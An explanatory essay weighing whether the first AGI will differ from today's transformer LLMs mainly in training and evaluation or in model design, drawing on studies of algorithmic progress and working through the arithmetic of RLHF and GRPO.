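# Will the first artificial general intelligence differ from today's systems in training and evaluation, or in model design?

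## What do the two expectations claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches a capable human across nearly all cognitive tasks. The term became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains why in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. She says some researchers felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, and they wanted to return to its original goal of building broadly capable machines.

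People who expect AGI disagree about what will set the first one apart from today's systems. Some expect a large learned model much like current ones, differing mainly in how its developers trained and tested it (the training view). Others expect a different design, one that builds models of the causes behind what it observes (the explanatory-design view). Both groups are comparing the first AGI with large language models.

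### Large language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text. A neural network consists of simple units connected by links, and each link has a weight, which is a number that training adjusts. Each unit's output depends on the weighted sum of the outputs that feed into it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern networks have up to trillions of weights and that modern LLMs are trained on trillions of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols.

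During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes an error, usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. A procedure called backpropagation works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error. The program makes those changes and moves on to more text. To write something, the finished model predicts the next token in the same way, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

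Most LLMs are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes information from the highest-scoring tokens into the current token's vector. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", attention can carry information about the trophy to the word "it". A second operation then processes each vector separately. Older recurrent networks read text one token at a time, carrying a running summary forward, and had more difficulty relating words that were far apart. Designers decide in advance to use attention and how many layers to include, while training determines which tokens attention scores as relevant.

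A standard LLM's weights stay fixed after training. If a user puts a few examples of an unfamiliar task into the conversation, the model can often do the task. This is called in-context learning, and its effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the text. A standard LLM has no mechanism for continual learning, which means learning new things permanently after deployment without losing earlier abilities.

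### Four things that a developer can change

Suppose that a developer has an LLM that often gets long multiplications wrong.

The developer could change the model design, also called the architecture. This is the network's structure, fixed before training, and consists of its parts, their connections and the computations they can perform. A new design might, for instance, run the same layers repeatedly on a hard problem instead of only once.

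The developer could also keep the design and change the training, which is everything that sets the weights: the data, the objective, the reward, the amount of computation and the optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes). For example, the model might attempt a million multiplications and receive a reward each time an automatic check confirms its answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

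Evaluation covers the tasks, scoring rules and conditions that people use to measure or reward a system's ability. If a developer tests a model on newly generated multiplications instead of ones that may have appeared in its training text, only the evaluation has changed. The last part is the harness, the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and repeated attempts. If the developer connects a calculator, the system will multiply correctly even though the model's weights are the same.

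Training, evaluation and model design overlap a little. A test score used as a reward belongs to both evaluation and training, and the AI researcher Shunyu Yao has argued that evaluation now matters more than training. A more important overlap, between training and design, concerns inductive bias, the preference for some solutions over others that a learner brings to its data. Griffiths and colleagues give an example. Someone learns that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. One learner, thinking of the number line, guesses "3,4 -> 5". Another guesses "3,4 -> 3" because it shares more characters with the original. Both guesses fit the data, so the difference comes from the learner. Griffiths and colleagues point out that a heavily trained network can have quite different inductive biases from an untrained network of the same design. Much of the disagreement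 between the two views is about how much training can change these biases.

### Statistical and explanatory models

A statistical model reproduces patterns in data but has no built-in representation of their causes. An explanatory, or mechanistic, model has parts that represent the causes, so it still applies when conditions change.

A table of every planet's position on every night for several centuries contains cycles, and anyone who finds them can predict next year's positions very well. Isaac Newton's law of gravity also predicts those positions. According to the law, the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where G is a constant.

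Now suppose that the Sun had twice its mass. Nothing in the table bears on this, because the Sun had its ordinary mass on every night in the record. With the law, the answer takes a few lines. For a planet of mass m on a circular orbit around a Sun of mass M, gravity must supply exactly the force that bends the planet's path into a circle:

G·M·m/r² = m·v²/r, so v = √(G·M/r)

One orbit therefore takes T = 2πr/v = 2π√(r³/(G·M)). Doubling M divides T by √2, so a planet at the Earth's distance would orbit in about 258 days instead of 365.

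Explanatory models can also depend on data. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who spent many years at Google, counts Newton's law of gravitation as a trained model because physicists estimate G from experiments that contain random error. He also gives an example in which a formula and a table represent the same function over a limited range. When the US Supreme Court meets, every justice shakes hands with every other, so n justices make n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table could list the same results for n from 0 to 9. If Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 handshakes, but the table would have no entry because it ends at 36 handshakes for nine justices.

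A test that stays within the familiar range cannot distinguish an AI system that has the formula from one that has the table. The popular term "world model" means an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop, including after an action. Such a model can be of either kind, so the same caution applies.

### The training view

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), gave an early statement of this view in 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes prosaic AI more loosely, as AI that looks like current systems.

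Christiano's main reason was that, over the preceding thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required their builders to understand how thinking works. He also saw no convincing argument that this trend had to stop short of AGI. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 per cent, without saying it was the most likely outcome, and argued that alignment researchers should prepare for it because they could start work on it at once.

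Christiano's category is also wider than the training view as people now tend to hold it. He allowed that the details of model architecture could still change without making an AGI any less prosaic. The transformer, introduced the year after he wrote, fits that description. Someone who holds the strict training view must also claim that the remaining progress to AGI is mostly a matter of data, rewards, computation and tests.

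### The explanatory-design view

The opposing view comes partly from an argument about language. At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about the success of probabilistic models. Chomsky replied that the field was using a notion of success new to science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". In an essay responding to Chomsky, Norvig agreed that engineering success is not the goal of science, but argued that it is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He had spent about fourteen years trying to make language systems work with logical rules before he switched to probabilistic models.

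Chomsky's technical argument, from the 1950s, was against Markov chains, which predict each word from a limited number of preceding words. In "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb has to agree with "she" however many times "ever" comes in between. A chain with n states can't ensure this agreement once there are more than n repetitions. Norvig concedes this but answers that it rules out Markov chains, not trained models in general. He seems to be right, because the limit came from the chain's design, and later designs without that limit, including the transformer, were still statistical.

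Another of Chomsky's examples was weaker. He observed that neither "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had occurred in anyone's experience of English, although only the first is grammatical. Norvig trained a crude word model on books from 1800 to 1954, before Chomsky published the sentence, and the model made the grammatical version about 10,000 times more probable.

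The remaining disagreement was about what a model is for. Norvig describes it with a distinction from the statistician Leo Breiman. One culture of statisticians assumes that nature has a fairly simple underlying form and uses data to estimate its parameters. The other accepts any function that predicts new data well, however complicated, without claiming that the function's form matches nature's. Chomsky objected to the second culture, but his objection concerned what counts as science. It has little bearing on AGI unless one also assumes that a system without explanations will be unable to do some of what people do.

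Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, who study both human cognition and machines, argued for something close to that premise in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They contrasted systems that put prediction first with systems that learn by building models. People use such models to explain what they see, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. They also listed the ingredients they thought human-like machines would need. Two are present early in infancy: an intuitive physics of solid, lasting objects and an intuitive psychology of agents with goals. Three more concern learning. Compositionality means building new ideas out of familiar parts, causality means that the learner's model resembles the process that produced the data, and learning-to-learn means using old tasks to speed up new ones.

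Their best-known illustration is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score, practised Frostbite for about 924 hours and still scored less than 10 per cent of what a professional games tester did after about two hours. Improved versions later came close to the professional's score, but one that eventually reached 83 per cent of it was below 3.5 per cent after two hours of play. Random button-pressing gets about 1.5 per cent. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched or passed the professional after 15 to 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score or only just beating a friend, while the DQN would have needed retraining.

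The human players brought a lifetime of experience to Frostbite, while the DQN started with no earlier training, so the comparison could be called unfair. Lake and colleagues agree, and say their point is that people never start from scratch, so the question is what form their prior knowledge takes. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens Frostbite as evidence about design, because a network with rich earlier training might close the gap without any new parts.

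Lake and colleagues are officially neutral about where the ingredients come from, and allow that a system might learn them instead of having them built in. But they doubt that ordinary training would be enough, and this is their real disagreement with the training view. They write that learning such representations from scratch, by gradual weight changes in a fixed architecture, "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available". Evolution could vary the brain's structure as well as the strength of its connections, whereas ordinary training varies only the weights. They suggest either searching over architectures or starting with child-like knowledge, or at least a strong bias towards it.

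They also proposed a version of the doubled Sun example that a laboratory can run. If a network has picked up something like Newtonian mechanics by learning to predict balls bouncing in a box, it should still make good predictions with different numbers of balls, other shapes, and a box tilted against gravity.

Lake and colleagues restrict their programme to AI that takes human cognition as its model and say that it has little bearing on other approaches. It is therefore not a forecast about AGI, and a machine that equalled people by quite different means would not refute them. Other writers have made the stronger claim. An article in ACM Queue applies it to LLMs, arguing that they are not scientific by nature and that there is good reason to think they never will be without new algorithmic paradigms. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, have proposed systems built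 around models of the world, and the physicist David Deutsch argues that creating new explanations needs a kind of program that nobody yet knows how to write.

### Where the two views leave gaps

It is easy to treat "new design" and "explanatory model" as the same thing. They can come apart in both directions.

Lake himself later co-authored the 2025 paper by Griffiths and colleagues, which argues that neural networks now match people fairly well on several abilities that once seemed to require built-in symbols. Some of the credit goes to the transformer, but much of it goes to scale and to meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems until it becomes good at learning new ones. A training method has therefore supplied abilities that many researchers expected only from a special design. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap in how reliably networks recombine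 familiar parts, and they note that a person learns a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while an LLM takes trillions.

There is also direct evidence that LLMs develop structure nobody designed. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors inside seven ordinary LLMs. They hypothesized that a vector for "cats chase dogs" encodes a set of pairs, each with a filler (cats) and a role (subject). Their formula is W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. It combines each filler vector f with its role vector r through a tensor product, which multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. It then adds up the products, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the total. When they fitted this equation to a network's vectors and replaced the real vectors with its output, the network behaved much as before. They could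 also edit the structure. After they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network responded as if the lawyer had been the clever one.

This is good evidence that training can produce organised internal structure in a standard design, but weaker evidence that it can produce explanatory models. Who helped whom in a sentence is a matter of grammar, and a system could represent it perfectly without being able to predict what would happen if one of the causes changed.

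Design and learned model are therefore separate questions, which gives four cases.

| | The system relies on statistical regularities | The system has a model of causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard design** (a transformer or close relative) | A bigger or better-trained LLM turns out to be enough. The training view is right. | Training leads an ordinary network to form an explanatory model in its weights. The training view is right about design, and its critics are right about what AGI needs. |
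| **New design** | A network with a different core operation, still fitted to predict data, gets there first. Neither view is right. | The design itself leads the system to represent objects, forces and goals. The explanatory-design view is right. |

People tend to leave the lower left case out of the debate, although it has a precedent. The transformer was a new design in 2017 and displaced recurrent networks in language modelling, but developers still trained it to predict the next token. If another design displaces the transformer in the same way, people who said "AGI needs a new architecture" will have been right, but not necessarily those who said "AGI needs explanatory models".

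Some systems will not fit the table neatly. For example, an ordinary LLM could write a physics simulation, run it through its harness and read the result. The explanatory model would then be in the program, outside the network, and the network would have the standard design. Such a system probably fits the training view, since the LLM learned to write the simulation, but a critic could fairly reply that the result came from the explanatory program.

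### How the definition of AGI changes the answer

The choice of definition matters because the question is about the first artificial general intelligence. A system will probably meet an easier definition sooner, which leaves less time for a new design to mature and replace the current one.

Early descriptions of general machine intelligence included physical skills. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. According to Mitchell, such requirements faded when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind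 grades systems on non-physical tasks. OpenAI's charter, however, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Scientific American reports, and much valuable work is physical.

A definition of AGI that covers only work done on a computer favours the training view. Such work leaves behind text, code and images, so training data are plentiful, and software can check many of the results automatically. For a physical task such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, there is no comparable archive of touch and movement, a mistake can break something, and the machine has to predict how its actions will affect objects it has never handled. Lake and colleagues expected intuitive physics to help under these conditions. They make the explanatory-design view more plausible than it is for office work, but they do not prove that a new design is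 necessary, because the machine might lack only data.

Other definitions are based on how a system acquires skills instead of which skills it has. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. Bakshi, a lawyer, concludes that neither a single architectural advance nor continued scaling will produce AGI alone. His argument is conceptual and includes no experiments, but his definition highlights a weakness of systems with fixed weights, which can pass examinations in a thousand subjects and still lose what they learned the day before unless the harness saved it.

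## How much past progress came from model design?

If new designs produced most of the progress in language models so far, another new design might well produce AGI. Progress that came mainly from data and computation would instead support the view that the first AGI will differ in training. These contributions are hard to separate because developers usually change the design, the data and the amount of computation together. Researchers therefore express each improvement as an equivalent increase in computation. If an old method takes 10 million arithmetic operations to reach some level of performance and a new one takes 5 million, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

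### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard collections of text. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (90 per cent interval about 2 to 22 months), which is a gain of about 2.83-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the study's total gain for the whole period at about 22,000-fold. By comparison, computer hardware following Moore's law improves about 32-fold in ten years.

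More computation still mattered more than better methods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarises Ho and colleagues' study as finding that larger computing budgets and more training data supplied 60 to 95 per cent of the gains in performance, and new algorithms 5 to 40 per cent. The team separately estimated the transformer's share, which MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* puts at almost two years of ordinary progress, or nearly 8-fold at this rate.

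The equation used the date to stand for everything that had improved, so it could not show whether the 22,000-fold gain came from hundreds of inventions or from two. It also relied on the assumption that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since conceded that this is false and that progress might have been as much as nine times slower than estimated.

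### Taking modern models apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations, removing or replacing one component of a model to see how much it contributed. They replaced one part at a time of a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million weights, with an older version and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach an error of 5.3. That error corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 0.5 per cent, so these were weak models.

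The gains were small. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, gave a 1.87-fold gain. Replacing an older optimiser with a modern one gave 1.67-fold, and a better way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44-fold. A new activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) gave 17 per cent. Changing the schedule for the size of the weight changes made less than 5 per cent difference.

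These gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four of the older parts at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare testing one old part in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

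They then tested the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading recurrent design before 2017, and found the modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale. Published estimates for three changes they did not test are about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each token, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these four gains gives about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small.

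### A gain that grows with scale

Most of the missing progress seems to come from the transformer's advantage growing with computation. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The transformer's error fell faster as computation increased. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites the first version of the paper, in which the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times at 10¹⁷.

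Two points are enough to work out a simple growth rule. Suppose that the gain g is proportional to some power b of the computation C. Then:

28/6 = (10¹⁷/10¹⁵)ᵇ = 100ᵇ

b = ln(4.67)/ln(100) ≈ 0.334

g(C) ≈ 6 × (C/10¹⁵)^0.334

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.2. Under this rule, the advantage is only 1.3-fold at 10¹³ operations but about 1,300-fold at 10²².

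The paper's fitted error curves lead to the same exponent. In these experiments, the error above an unavoidable minimum falls in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.089 for the retro transformer, where C is computation. To reach the same error, the LSTM needs computation proportional to the transformer's computation raised to the power 0.089/0.067, or 1.33. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the transformer's therefore grows as the transformer's computation to the power 0.33.

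Extrapolating this way is risky because the result depends heavily on the exact points used. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho quotes slightly different points for the same comparison, 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, which give an exponent of 0.42. At 10²³ operations, roughly the size of the largest training runs in the study's trend line, the advantage would be about 13,600-fold instead of 2,800-fold. No LSTM in the experiments used more than 10¹⁷ operations, so both figures extend the trend to a million times more computation than was tested. Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and notes that the growth rule might change with scale.

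Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value grew with scale, a revised way to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times as much computation make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 corrected these figures to roughly 2.8 and 3.5. The correction doesn't alter the kind of network used, so it is mainly a change in training.

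At 2023 computing budgets, replacing LSTMs with transformers under the old rule for allocating compute gave a 352-fold gain. Correcting that rule gave another 3.7-fold, and everything else gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold. Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, which puts the transformer's share of that gain at 72 per cent. Better data might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000.

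The total is less certain than the shares. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives an earlier figure of 6,930-fold, about twice the revised one. In the revised paper, changing the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent can put the total anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The transformer and the corrected spending rule still account for most of the progress throughout that range.

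This also explains how a single invention can look like steady progress. If developers had adopted a modern transformer once and then only made it bigger, their efficiency would have appeared to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all against the transformer they were already using.

### Sorting the changes since 2018

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) uses these results in a broader account. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a different paradigm to succeed LLMs, says that he is no expert and has never trained an LLM. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and the corrected spending rule, changes to the core learning method have contributed less than a 10-fold improvement since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. This category covers both design changes and optimisers.

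Byrnes treats methods for handling long texts separately. The original transformer could in principle process a text of any length, but it soon ran short of memory. Later versions of attention store less information about each token, and other techniques adapt a model trained on short texts to longer ones. He thinks these methods are very important but has no figure for how much they contributed.

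Another category is work on making a program run well on particular chips. Byrnes guesses that this could bring a 20-fold gain over a careless early version, and perhaps a 3-fold gain over a version from some months later. The gains are limited because a program can't use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit. A commenter on the first version of his post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, argued that the gain was closer to 2-fold, since large training runs had always used a similar fraction of their chips' capacity.

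Byrnes's last two categories are better data and changes that a measure of efficiency doesn't capture well, such as training on human preferences, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the ability to handle images.

To check his account, Byrnes looked at the cost of matching GPT-2, a model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, running the program more efficiently 2.5, and better data 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600. The training costs support only the total, and a different split could fit just as well.

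### The case for data

Byrnes's 8-fold figure for data reflects an argument Beren Millidge makes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge compares two transformers, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He says that they have practically the same architecture and training set-up, but that Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also saw huge amounts of mathematics, code and question-and-answer text that its developers had produced to teach the skills they wanted. He compares Llama 2 to a child who has never been to school, and Qwen3 to one whose parents have spent years preparing them for a particular exam.

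The comparison can't separate the quality of Qwen3's data from its quantity, and Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. He proposes training an old and a new recipe on old and new data, with computation held constant, to see where the gains come from.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. A recipe included the network's design, optimiser and training settings. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, newer data helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computation, and newer recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

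This is the best direct support for Millidge so far, but it covers only the period after the transformer arrived. A comparison starting with LSTMs could have given the opposite result. The two gains also overlap. Patel and Han report that the newest recipe and newest data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold.

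The result for data may not hold for the largest models either. A small network has little capacity to spare, so it gains a lot when developers remove poor text, but a large one may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Patel and Han make this point and also note that their tests favor some kinds of data over others.

Gundlach and colleagues give data a smaller role partly because of the test they chose. They measured how well a model predicts text, and a model trained on textbooks may predict textbooks better without predicting web pages better. They ran no experiments on datasets and relied on a published comparison, in which most older web collections were within 3-fold of one another but the best new one was 10-fold better. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach adds that GPT-2's developers had repeated a small dataset many times. He attributes part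 of the later gain to using more text and repeating it less, and estimates the effect of better text alone at 2-fold to 4-fold. Changes to data still count as training, so the disagreement with Millidge matters more for the economics of data than for how much progress came from model design.

Millidge reasons that if developers have to pay experts to demonstrate one skill after another, their models probably lack the core learning ability that an AGI would need. He therefore does not see his argument as good news for reaching AGI quickly. Data could account for most recent progress and still not be enough to produce AGI.

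### How fast has progress been?

The published rates differ so much partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it includes | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | All improvements in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Design and training methods at 2023 budgets, with no separate factor for data | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach | Small GPT-2-style models with fixed size and data, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
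| Patel and Han | Recipes and data together in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Dario Amodei, as quoted by Byrnes | Methods and more efficient use of hardware | about 4-fold |
| Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | Methods and data, including training after the initial text prediction | about 10-fold |

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made his guess in 2025. At a constant rate, the improvement would come to about 16,000-fold in seven years, which Byrnes finds hard to believe for models that were transformers throughout. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its programs drop from using 60 per cent of the chips' capacity to 40 per cent, and engineers raise the figure back to 60. The engineers may call this a 1.5-fold improvement in method, but anyone who multiplies it by the full increase in chips has counted the same gain twice. Some of Byrnes's readers suggested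 that Amodei may also have meant only the recent rate.

Ho gives his own guess an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year. He also finds the guess odd, because 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2 despite a fairly similar design. His explanation is partly better data and partly gains that grow with scale. His observation that models had kept improving over the preceding year, even though the computation used in training had grown little, supports the data explanation.

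### Could a better design go unnoticed?

Most of the design changes that researchers have measured since 2018 have been small, which favours the training view. Gundlach's later study provides some evidence for the other side. It examined a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed error as quickly as possible. Changes to the architecture contributed more than any other category, and progress of 1.6-fold a year compounds to nearly 30-fold over seven years. But he had an AI model sort the entries into categories, and some of the winning tricks work only at that small size. The contest's founder doesn't expect all of them to carry over to larger models.

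The largest gain nevertheless came from a change of design, and its size would have been hard to predict. By the growth rule above, the transformer would have been only about 30 per cent ahead in a comparison at 10¹³ operations, and a badly chosen learning rate could easily have hidden that lead. A future design might even do worse than the transformer in small tests and better in large ones. It would also have to compete with a method that thousands of engineers have spent years tuning. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that uneven tuning may have affected their own comparison, since better settings for large LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

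Mixture-of-experts designs may already be an example. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a gain of about 2-fold at any scale, but Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating 7-fold at 10²² operations and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰. The estimates disagree badly, but both studies found that the advantage grows with computation.

Forethought also gives a reason to think that a better design would not stay hidden for long, because such a design becomes easier to recognise as budgets grow, even in a clumsy version. If nobody had invented the transformer, a poor implementation of it today might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM. But someone would have to run a large test to see this. Few organisations can afford one, and those that can have little reason to pay for it when the small test looks disappointing.

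The precedent is also only partly helpful to the explanatory-design view, because the transformer won as a statistical learner, by fitting data more efficiently.

### Abilities that extra computation cannot buy

Compute-equivalent gain can be calculated only if the old method would reach the required performance with enough computation, and some methods never would. For instance, a Markov chain that predicts from only the last few words cannot reliably match a verb to a subject further back, however long it trains. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain is undefined when the old method stops improving below the required level, because it would need infinite computation.

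Other improvements matter because they make a large training run possible. Patel and Han think this was the main contribution of model research after 2019. In a big network, the weight changes can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, and the data can overflow the chips' memory. A design that prevents these failures may save little in a small model that was never at risk of them.

The LSTM comparison probably misses some of the transformer's value for a similar reason. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on sequences of 128 tokens, about a paragraph. Attention was supposed to help most with words that are far apart, but an experiment on single paragraphs can't measure how well a model uses something it read 50 pages earlier.

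## What separates today's strongest systems from GPT-3?

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, already used the transformer, the design change behind the largest measured gain in efficiency. Comparing GPT-3 with the systems of late 2026 shows what developers have added since. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned by predicting the next token in about 300 billion tokens of text. It could take in roughly 2,000 tokens at once.

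Most public knowledge of newer designs comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose developers often publish technical reports.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Leading systems (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Design** | A transformer that uses all its weights on every token | In open-weight models, descendants of the transformer that use a small part of the network on each token, with cheaper attention and sometimes recurrent layers. Closed developers publish little. |
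| **Training** | Next-token prediction | Next-token prediction on far more text, then training on human preferences and reinforcement learning with automatic checks |
| **Harness** | Software that passes text to the model and returns its continuation | Software that lets the model run programs, search the web and work for hours |

### Learning from human preferences

A model trained only to predict text may continue a request instead of answering it. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 could respond with similar requests. In 2022 OpenAI described a three-step remedy.

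People first wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 trained on these by ordinary next-token prediction. The model then wrote several answers to each request, and people ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives an answer a score r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

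If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made.

In the last step, the language model wrote new answers, and reinforcement learning changed its weights so that its answers would score higher. Training also penalized the model for moving far from its starting point, because a reward model only approximates human judgement and overrates some strange answers.

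OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had the same design but was more than a hundred times larger. Much of the gain probably came from the smaller model doing what the user asked, but a small model trained this way would still know less than a large one.

### Learning from checked answers

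Human ratings are slow to collect, and people can prefer an answer that merely looks right. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer, which makes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards possible. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses it to train the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

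Suppose that a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The training program subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation:

mean = 2/8 = 0.25

standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433

correct attempt: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73

wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58

These results are called advantages. The program raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, with a weight of 0.58. If seven of the eight attempts had been correct, each correct attempt would have had an advantage of 0.38, and the wrong one an advantage of −2.65.

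A simplified case shows how far one update can move the model. Suppose that it begins by factorising an equation with probability 25 per cent and by guessing with probability 75 per cent, and that only factorising works. The network computes a score for each option, and the odds between them are e raised to the difference between the scores. Averaged over the eight attempts, the push on the factorising score is:

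(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25)/8 ≈ 0.43

The factors 0.75 and 0.25 measure how strongly a change in the factorising score affects the logarithm of each option's probability. The guessing score falls by the same amount as the factorising score rises. With a step size of 0.5, the difference between the scores grows by 0.43, and the probability of factorising rises from 25 to about 34 per cent. In a real network, the update changes weights that also affect other problems, so practice on one equation can help with the next. Practical versions limit the size of each update.

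The reward doesn't distinguish good steps from useless ones within a correct attempt, so both become more probable. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs problems that the model already solves occasionally.

Even if such training only makes an existing ability more reliable, that matters a great deal on longer problems. A model with a 25 per cent chance per attempt already has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in eight. But if a solution needs five independent steps and the model gets each one right 25 per cent of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds 59 per cent of the time. The model can then start to earn rewards on problems that were practically out of reach.

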